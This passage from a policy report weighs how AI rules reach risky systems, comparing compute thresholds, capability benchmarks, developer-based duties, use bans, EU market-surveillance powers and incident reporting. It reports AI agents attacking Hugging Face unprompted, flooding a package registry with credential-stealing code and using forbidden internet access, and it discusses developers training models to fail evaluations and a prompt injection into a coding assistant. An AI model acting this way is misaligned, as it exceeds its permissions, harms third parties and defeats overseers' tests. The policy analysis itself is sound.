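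*Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) defines regulatory disasters as catastrophes that result at least partly from a failure in the design or operation of the rules meant to prevent them. Lawmakers usually have to repair a bad design, while an agency can often improve the operation itself. The British law that left out Synnovis had a design fault. The failure over Amazon was one of operation, because the Treasury already had the power it needed and didn't use it. West involved both, since the programme was designed to rely on self-reporting, but officials could still have compared their records with those of Texas.

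In many cases, somebody outside the responsible office already had the important facts. Texas had the West company's chemical inventory, the Justice Department had quoted Change's own statements about its importance, and the London hospitals knew who tested their patients' blood.

Self-reporting can also fail when organisations do file their forms. Anderson (2019) told a Senate committee that, by one estimate, more than 2,700 chemical sites had misreported how far a toxic release could cause harm. Compute thresholds share this weakness, because none of the jurisdictions compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to check developers' figures.

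### How AI models differ from infrastructure

Change and Synnovis were victims, and the harm spread because others depended on them. Such a company should be assessed by who would be harmed if it stopped working. An AI model, by contrast, can help someone do harm, or do it by itself, as OpenAI's agents did. That risk depends on what the model can do and who can get access to it. The number of users is a poor measure of this risk, since one malicious user may be enough to cause harm.

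West is the closest of the older cases to this kind of danger, because the hazard was in the company's own building. But the explosive power of a ton of ammonium nitrate hasn't changed since the government set its threshold, whereas a model can gain abilities from further training or better tools.

Some models may also become infrastructure. If hundreds of hospitals relied on one model to read scans, its failure would resemble the attack on Change Healthcare, and regulators would need to know whether the hospitals could switch to another model. A model can be dangerous in one of these ways and harmless in the other, so regulators are unlikely to find both kinds of danger with a single test.

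The two kinds of danger also develop at different speeds. Change built up its customers and exclusive contracts over years, and they couldn't leave quickly even after the attack. A list that officials update once a year could have caught up with it. Model weights move much faster. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, a copy is 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes

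(2.8 × 10^12 × 8) / 10^9 = 22,400 seconds

or a little over six hours. A regulator that designated the model a week after its release could impose duties on Moonshot, but it couldn't recall the copies. Many would also be abroad. Bommasani and colleagues note that governments can apply rules on pesticides or building safety within a territory, which is much harder with computing.

The evidence is also weaker for AI. Of the five AI cases in the table, only the one involving OpenAI's prototype includes a real attack. The cases show that the rules leave out some models that have abilities similar to those of covered models or that might be dangerous in other ways. They don't show that covering those models would have prevented any damage. Still, if regulators waited for damage before deciding whether to cover open-weight models, they would be too late.

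### Whether designation would have helped

Designation can give a regulator authority over an organisation and a reason to study it. Synnovis is the strongest case for authority, because no regulator could make it protect its laboratories against disruption. The strongest case for study is Change Healthcare, since officials who understood its role could have prepared emergency payments. SVB's supervisors already had both authority and data. Even if the Commission could designate ESM3, it would lack good tests to apply.

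The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 shows that bringing a company under regulation achieves little if the rules don't require enough of it. Colonial operated 5,500 miles of pipeline and delivered nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. After ransomware hit its business computers, Colonial shut the whole pipeline for about a week, and petrol ran short across the Southeast.

Pipelines already belonged to an officially critical sector, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for their security for about two decades. The TSA could have issued binding rules but relied on voluntary guidelines, even though high-voltage electricity grids already had mandatory rules, according to E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight*.

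The TSA listed the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems, which it chose by the volume they carried. Colonial was almost certainly on the list, given its size. The owners then decided for themselves which of their facilities were critical. Gordon (2021) told the Senate in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that owners had reported no critical facilities in at least 34 of the 100 systems.

The TSA and Colonial had discussed a detailed cybersecurity review twice before the attack, but Colonial put it off, citing the pandemic and an office move. Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021) says it is unknown whether the review would have helped. Colonial said it had already paid four independent firms to assess its security. Its chief executive later agreed at a Senate hearing that companies should use multifactor authentication,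 according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline on Gaps in Cybersecurity*. Almost three years later, attackers got into Change Healthcare through a portal without multifactor authentication.

Within three weeks of the attack, the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, and in July it required protective measures. Operators it designates as critical must now have their security plans approved and test their response to an attack every year. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimates the paperwork, including some voluntary reviews, at 80,231 hours a year for 100 operators. That is about 800 hours each, or less than half of one full-time job. The TSA could have imposed such duties years earlier without designating anyone new.

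The federal framework for reviewing AI models is also voluntary on paper, so a developer could postpone a review as Colonial did.

### Selection bias

Cases like these give a one-sided picture, because people investigate failures much more often than successes. In *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, Bennear (2017) observes that reviews after a crisis all too often find too little regulation or enforcement. Some of those findings are surely right, but a rule that accepts any risk will sometimes be followed by a disaster even if it works as intended. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013) reports this argument by Carrigan and Coglianese, who warn against assuming after every disaster that the rules need changing.

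A study of explosions alone would miss useful comparisons such as the fire in Athens, Texas, about a year after the West explosion. It destroyed another fertilizer business that kept ammonium nitrate in wooden bins and had no sprinklers, but the fertilizer didn't explode. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016), local fire officials had often toured the site, and state officials had made the owner repair old machinery. Those visits may have helped, or Athens may just have been lucky.

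The drawbacks of over-inclusion get even less attention, though every low-risk site in a long queue can delay the inspection of a dangerous one. About 40,000 sites initially reported to the chemical security programme that missed West, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes a backlog of seven to nine years in reviewing security plans and visiting sites.

The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a policy brief that favours narrowly targeted AI rules, makes a similar complaint about the 16 critical sectors, arguing that they are too broad a basis for heavier AI rules. The sectors include makers of perfume and car paint, and three of them account for more than half of the American economy by the government's figures. The brief concedes that this breadth makes sense for sharing information about threats, which was the categories' original purpose.

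Two proposed American cybersecurity rules show how much the weight of the duties matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) gives their estimated costs. A TSA rule would make about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators spend $2.14 billion over ten years, mostly on full security programmes. CISA's incident-reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations for $1.4 billion over 11 years. Per organisation and year, that comes to

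$2.14 billion / (293 × 10) ≈ $730,000

$1.4 billion / (316,000 × 11) ≈ $400

A rule can therefore cover a thousand times as many organisations and still cost less in total, if it asks little of each.

### What it costs to move a threshold

An invented example shows how to weigh misses against over-inclusion. Suppose there are 200 models, of which ten are dangerous, and a regulator is choosing between two compute thresholds:

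| | High threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Dangerous models caught | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Harmless models covered | 13 | 51 | +38 |

The lower threshold adds 40 models and catches two more dangerous ones, so the regulator has to supervise 20 extra models for each extra catch. If supervising one model costs c and each catch averts harm worth H, lowering the threshold pays only if

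2H > 40c, or H > 20c

The lower threshold covers 60 models to catch nine. That average, fewer than seven models per catch, makes lowering the threshold look about three times as good as it is.

The answer depends on the expected harm, H, which is the damage multiplied by its probability. If supervising a model cost as much as the TSA's rule costs per operator, 20c would be $14.6 million a year. A model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected harm of $10 million, so the lower threshold wouldn't be worth its cost. It would be worth it if the chance were 2 percent, because the expected harm would then be $20 million.

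Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely yet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also argues that misuse thresholds should start from expected harm, but it reports large uncertainties for cyberattacks and still lacks expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of a biological attack.

The calculation also assumes that supervision always works. If it prevented the harm only one time in four, each extra catch would have to involve harm worth more than 80c. Colonial is a reason to take that possibility seriously. If supervision did always work, but the duties for the 40 extra models cost a tenth as much, the figure would fall to 2c.

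A regulator with a fixed number of staff has a further problem, because covering more models leaves less time for each. Suppose its supervision prevents harm from 60 percent of the dangerous models it covers under the high threshold, but from only 40 percent under the lower one. It would then stop

7 × 0.6 = 4.2 dangerous models with the high threshold

9 × 0.4 = 3.6 with the lower one

and the lower threshold would be worse even though it misses fewer models.

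Even a fixed threshold can stretch a regulator in this way. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The Commission expects the AI Office to have about 111 safety and compliance staff, which would then mean roughly one to three models per person.

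## Ways for AI rules to reach risky systems outside their categories

Officials can use designation and case-by-case decisions to reach AI systems that a compute threshold misses, but only if they notice those systems. Other approaches are to test what a model can do, regulate its developer, ban particular products and uses, give authorities power over dangerous systems, require incident reports, or treat AI as critical infrastructure. Each would reach some, but not all, of the systems that existing rules miss.

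### Testing what a model can do

The AI Act defines its strictest tier by comparison with the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify how to make the comparison. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes that a developer run its model on a set of existing benchmarks, combine the results into one score and compare it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses.

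They propose six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 contains hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The other two measure how well a model carries out longer software and machine-learning tasks on its own.

To weight the results, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. They tried it on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. One combination accounted for 69 percent of the variation:

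S = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is the share of correct answers. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives

S ≈ 2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

GPT-4o, the reference model in the trial, scored 0.99. The test would therefore have put DeepSeek-V3 in the strictest tier, although its training compute was about a third of the Act's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about four times the threshold, scored 0.52 and would have been outside that tier. But the result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. If the regulator had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, DeepSeek-V3 would have been outside the tier too.

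The tests require little money or time from developers. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too burdensome if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks would then require at most $6,000 and 18 working days. In the illustrative version, a weak model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The regulator would have more to do, since it would have to update the benchmarks, the reference score and the instructions every six months.

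The trial also showed how such a test can miss a capable model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored 50 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the first step of the process would have excluded it. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that they set the test up badly for R1 and say that a real one would need much more rigour. Their robustness checks don't address this problem. When they removed any one benchmark, about 95 percent of pairs of models stayed in the same order, but a model that can't finish its answers does badly on every benchmark.

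A developer could also deliberately produce a low score by training the model to fail or testing it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a poor score would damage the developer's reputation, that whistleblowers or statistical checks could reveal the training, and that the regulator's own result should count if it is substantially higher than the developer's. The last safeguard is the most convincing, but the regulator would need access to the model and staff who can test it well.

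General benchmarks are a poor way to find specialised dangers. ESM3 can't take them because it can't answer questions in English, so a regulator would need separate tests for biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably do well on the general benchmarks, given its results on hacking tasks, but testing it wouldn't be of much use unless it happened before Moonshot published the weights.

### Regulating the developer

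Rules could instead apply to a company and everything it does with advanced AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties could then cover unreleased models and include protecting secret algorithms and vetting staff.

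Such a law would have covered OpenAI's research prototype without argument about its compute or whether it was on the market. It would also avoid disputes about when a changed model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it found in any of its models, with an extra report before a particularly risky decision.

Such rules would burden few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, which a small regulator could manage. A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but they point out that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. This would also be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier.

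Spending is a better test than revenue for a young company, but the hypothetical start-up that spent about $190 million on its model would probably still fall below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a mixed test, which would cover any company that had trained a model with 10^26 operations or $100 million worth of compute. This test would cover the start-up but revive disputes about how to count compute.

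The approach is much weaker against dangerous models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say "we do not have any very good answer" for those models. They argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, because the most advanced models bring new risks. They also recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who built the model.

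That reply is reasonable, but K3.1 Pro's hacking results show that the gap matters more now than when they wrote in July 2025. Moonshot might spend enough to meet the test, though it's unclear whether an American law could reach a company in Beijing. But someone who downloaded the weights and trained them further on hacking would spend far less.

Specialised developers could also fall outside the rules, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts only research on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company could spend $2 billion on protein design and still not be covered. The wording would therefore exclude ESM3 for much the same reason as the AI Act does.

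### Banning particular products and uses

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It applies regardless of a model's compute, its generality or its developer's revenue.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added two bans. The first covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material.

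Under the regulation's recitals, a provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended to make such material, or if it offers a system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters or a way to report abuse. A business that uses an AI system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make the banned material. The ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoons or depictions of unidentifiable people.

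The harm that led to the ban was well documented. In early 2026, the research group AI Forensics estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had been producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak (cited in Gomez, Harré and colleagues, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). The Commission and three British and Irish regulators opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Compute would have been a useless test for this harm because, although xAI trains some of the largest models known, a small image generator can humiliate someone just as badly.

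Enforcement has only just begun. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU.

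One day is too short to judge a law with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop nudification tools from spreading. That is a sensible place to start, because the owner of a small website may be harder to find than an app store or advertising network. National authorities will have to do much of the remaining work, because most independent nudification sites are probably outside the AI Office's scope. The Office supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms.

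Ball and Ramakrishnan object more broadly to regulating uses because lawmakers can't foresee most of them and may write rules that are far too wide. Their example is a Texas bill that might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. The EU's ban largely avoids this problem because it names a specific harm. But a ban on misuse does little when the danger comes from the model itself, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

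The rule about safeguards could be useful in other fields. Lawmakers could, for example, ban biological models that repeatedly help users design dangerous pathogens unless the developer has taken reasonable precautions. Such a rule could cover ESM3 whether or not the model counts as general-purpose, and EvolutionaryScale could point to its filtered training data as a precaution. But the rule would be much harder to apply to proteins than to images, because an inspector can see what an image shows but can't tell whether a protein would be harmful by looking at its sequence.

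Open-weight models are also a problem for this kind of rule, because a provider can't add a filter to copies on other people's computers as it can to its own website. The recitals take into account how a provider released its system when they describe what it must do about later misuse.

### Powers over dangerous systems

Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act let authorities act against an AI system after it reaches the market. The work starts with national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law. Article 79 sets out the procedure:

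1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
3. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter limit.
4. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. It must tell the Commission and the other member states.
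5. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar action. For prohibited practices, such as the new ban on sexual images, the period is 30 days. If there is an objection, the Commission decides.

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. After evaluating such a system, the authority can order the company to remove the danger by a deadline. The authority must inform the Commission, which reviews the order and decides whether it was justified.

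Article 82 applies only to systems in the Act's high-risk category. If a system is dangerous but isn't high-risk and breaks no rule, an authority can evaluate it under Article 79 but can't order a change under either article. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start to apply until December 2027, so Article 82 will probably be little use before then.

ESM3 falls into this gap because protein design isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an authority would find few rules that a service based on the model could break. The Act also exempts most systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, and a recall of an open-weight model wouldn't remove downloaded copies. For OpenAI's prototype, there would be the same dispute over whether the company had put it into service or was only testing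 it.

The July amendments gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. A national authority can ask the office to act, but under the European Union's text the office has up to four months to say whether it will. A response within four months may be soon enough when a company can switch off the service, but not when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

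The EU could close much of the gap by extending Article 82 to every AI system that poses a serious danger. This would add little burden until an authority used it, because companies would not have to file anything in advance. A company could obey every rule and still have to change or withdraw a product, much as Anthropic had to in June 2026. Companies would object to that, but Article 82 already allows it for high-risk systems, and it requires an evaluation first and a Commission review afterwards. The American action had neither a published test nor a comparable review.

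Even a broad power can go unused, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's did before the explosion in West, Texas. Authorities need some way to learn about a danger before they can evaluate it.

### Requiring reports of incidents

Incident reports can supply that information, even about dangers that no category covers. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", but defines these narrowly as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

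Bastians and Herbosch explain in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that lawmakers wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The closest fit for the Hugging Face intrusion is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines aren't binding.

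OpenAI did report the intrusion. In a separate incident in May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI apparently didn't tell the AI Office about that incident, and Bastians and Herbosch think the unclear definition may be part of the reason.

Gomez and colleagues examined the wider question of which incidents such rules detect. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria ask:

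- whether AI was a cause;
- whether the rules exclude that kind of incident, as they may for military uses;
- whether it involved help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a loss of control, which require action even before anyone is harmed;
- whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents;
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe the harm was;
- whether other countries are needed to contain it;
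- whether it did permanent damage with effects abroad;
- whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and the Grok images. Two led to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The other three did not meet the criteria: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a case of military targeting, and a failure to pass on a credible warning.

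The exercise revealed several weaknesses in existing laws. Most of the reporting duties in the AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only after harm has occurred. Both laws also treat incidents individually. A single fake image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions of them together would rate 4 or 5. Some legal terms, such as "serious harm" to health, don't specify what a developer should measure.

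Other harms have no clear beginning, so there is no single incident to report. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such problems the way banks monitor fraud, and acting when the rate rises above an agreed level.

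Their results don't show how often the criteria would be right, because they chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves. The judgements also left some room for choice, since the Grok images and the psychological harm each qualified only when assessed as a group of related incidents. Neither reached the "severe" level in any one category of the numerical scale. The study is more useful for finding gaps than for estimating how many incidents a new rule would catch.

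California may soon change its rules. A governor's order has asked state officials to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants developers to report certain events even if nobody was harmed. These include the theft of unreleased weights, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and a model getting around its developer's controls. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general models, including internal ones and those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

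These rules would clearly have covered OpenAI's prototype, and they might have produced an early warning. If OpenAI had been required to immediately report the forbidden internet access its staff saw in late May, the state would have known more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state would also have needed people who could understand the report and ask OpenAI how it was responding.

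Reporting takes less work than full supervision. Companies could avoid it by looking less carefully for incidents, so LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. Bastians and Herbosch also suggest protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation rules do. That would probably bring in more reports, but overly broad protection could excuse a company that had ignored obvious warnings.

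The proposed duty would still apply only to frontier developers. EvolutionaryScale and probably Moonshot have never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so neither would have to report anything. Once a model's weights are public, its developer may also never hear about an incident that someone causes with a copy.

### Treating AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to make AI the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. The group's paper *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector broadly to include companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

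Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency. The government would identify the most important AI companies and share threat intelligence with them. AI companies would also come under the federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, once it takes effect. The group also wants Congress to have officials develop enforceable security standards with the industry.

The proposal is mainly about protecting AI companies from attack. The group points out that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025. The assistant had 964,000 installations, and only a mistake in the instructions stopped them from running.

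Protecting AI companies can also protect other people. A secure coding assistant is safer for everyone who uses it, and a model that criminals can't steal is harder for them to misuse. But security against outsiders doesn't stop a company's own models from doing harm. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies would probably have been part of the protected sector, and intelligence about foreign hackers wouldn't have helped either of them. Protection against theft also makes no difference when a developer gives a model's weights away.

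Former officials quoted in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* also doubt that a new AI sector would work well. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted a fight over which agency would lead it. Bob Kolasky, a former head of risk management at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said the existing 16 sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

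The White House set a precedent for refusing AI its own critical infrastructure sector in 2024, when it decided against one for space systems, partly because they were already part of many other sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, whereas no agency covers the risks of AI, and that threats such as poisoned training data are new. These are good reasons to make some agency responsible for those risks, but they don't show that AI needs a separate sector, since it is at least as widespread in other industries as space technology.

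The government may be able to get many of the benefits of a new sector more easily. Hayden told CyberScoop that a programme introduced in July, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use it to bring in the main AI developers without first settling who should lead a new sector. Kolasky expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually.

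The Mercatus Center addressed the opposite problem, the risk that AI poses to infrastructure. In early 2024 it accepted that AI in systems such as power grids might need regulation, but wanted Congress to limit any rules to a short list of the most essential systems. It cited a Senate bill that was meant to be narrow but might have covered driverless taxis and data-centre cooling software.

A short list would keep costs down and would suit a model that hospitals or power companies depend on. It would do nothing about ESM3 or K3.1 Pro, because their danger doesn't depend on who relies on them. It could also leave out important suppliers, as CISA's list left out Change Healthcare. Writing the list into law would make such omissions harder to correct, but the Mercatus Center argues that officials tend to expand any list they control. Congress could set the criteria and a maximum length and let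 officials choose the names, which would limit expansion and still allow corrections. Officials would need to look at suppliers as well as operators, as British regulators could under the new cyber bill.

### The proposals applied to three systems

K3.1 Pro is the open-weight model in this table, and OpenAI's research prototype is the unreleased one.

| Proposal | ESM3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenAI's prototype |
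|---|---|---|---|
| General capability tests under the AI Act | No; it would need tests for biology | Probably, but the test must come before release | Capable enough, but the Act may not apply |
| Duties for developers that spend over $1 billion | No | Depends on Moonshot's spending and the law's reach; people who modify copies escape | Yes |
| EU ban on sexual images | No, though a similar ban could cover biological design | Only for that harm | No |
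| Articles 79 and 82 | An authority could evaluate it but would find few rules to enforce | Very limited, and no recall of copies | Only if OpenAI had put it into service |
| Incident reports as LawAI proposes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| AI as critical infrastructure | Would help protect the developer, not people at risk from misuse | No control over copies | Would help prevent theft, but not attacks by the model |
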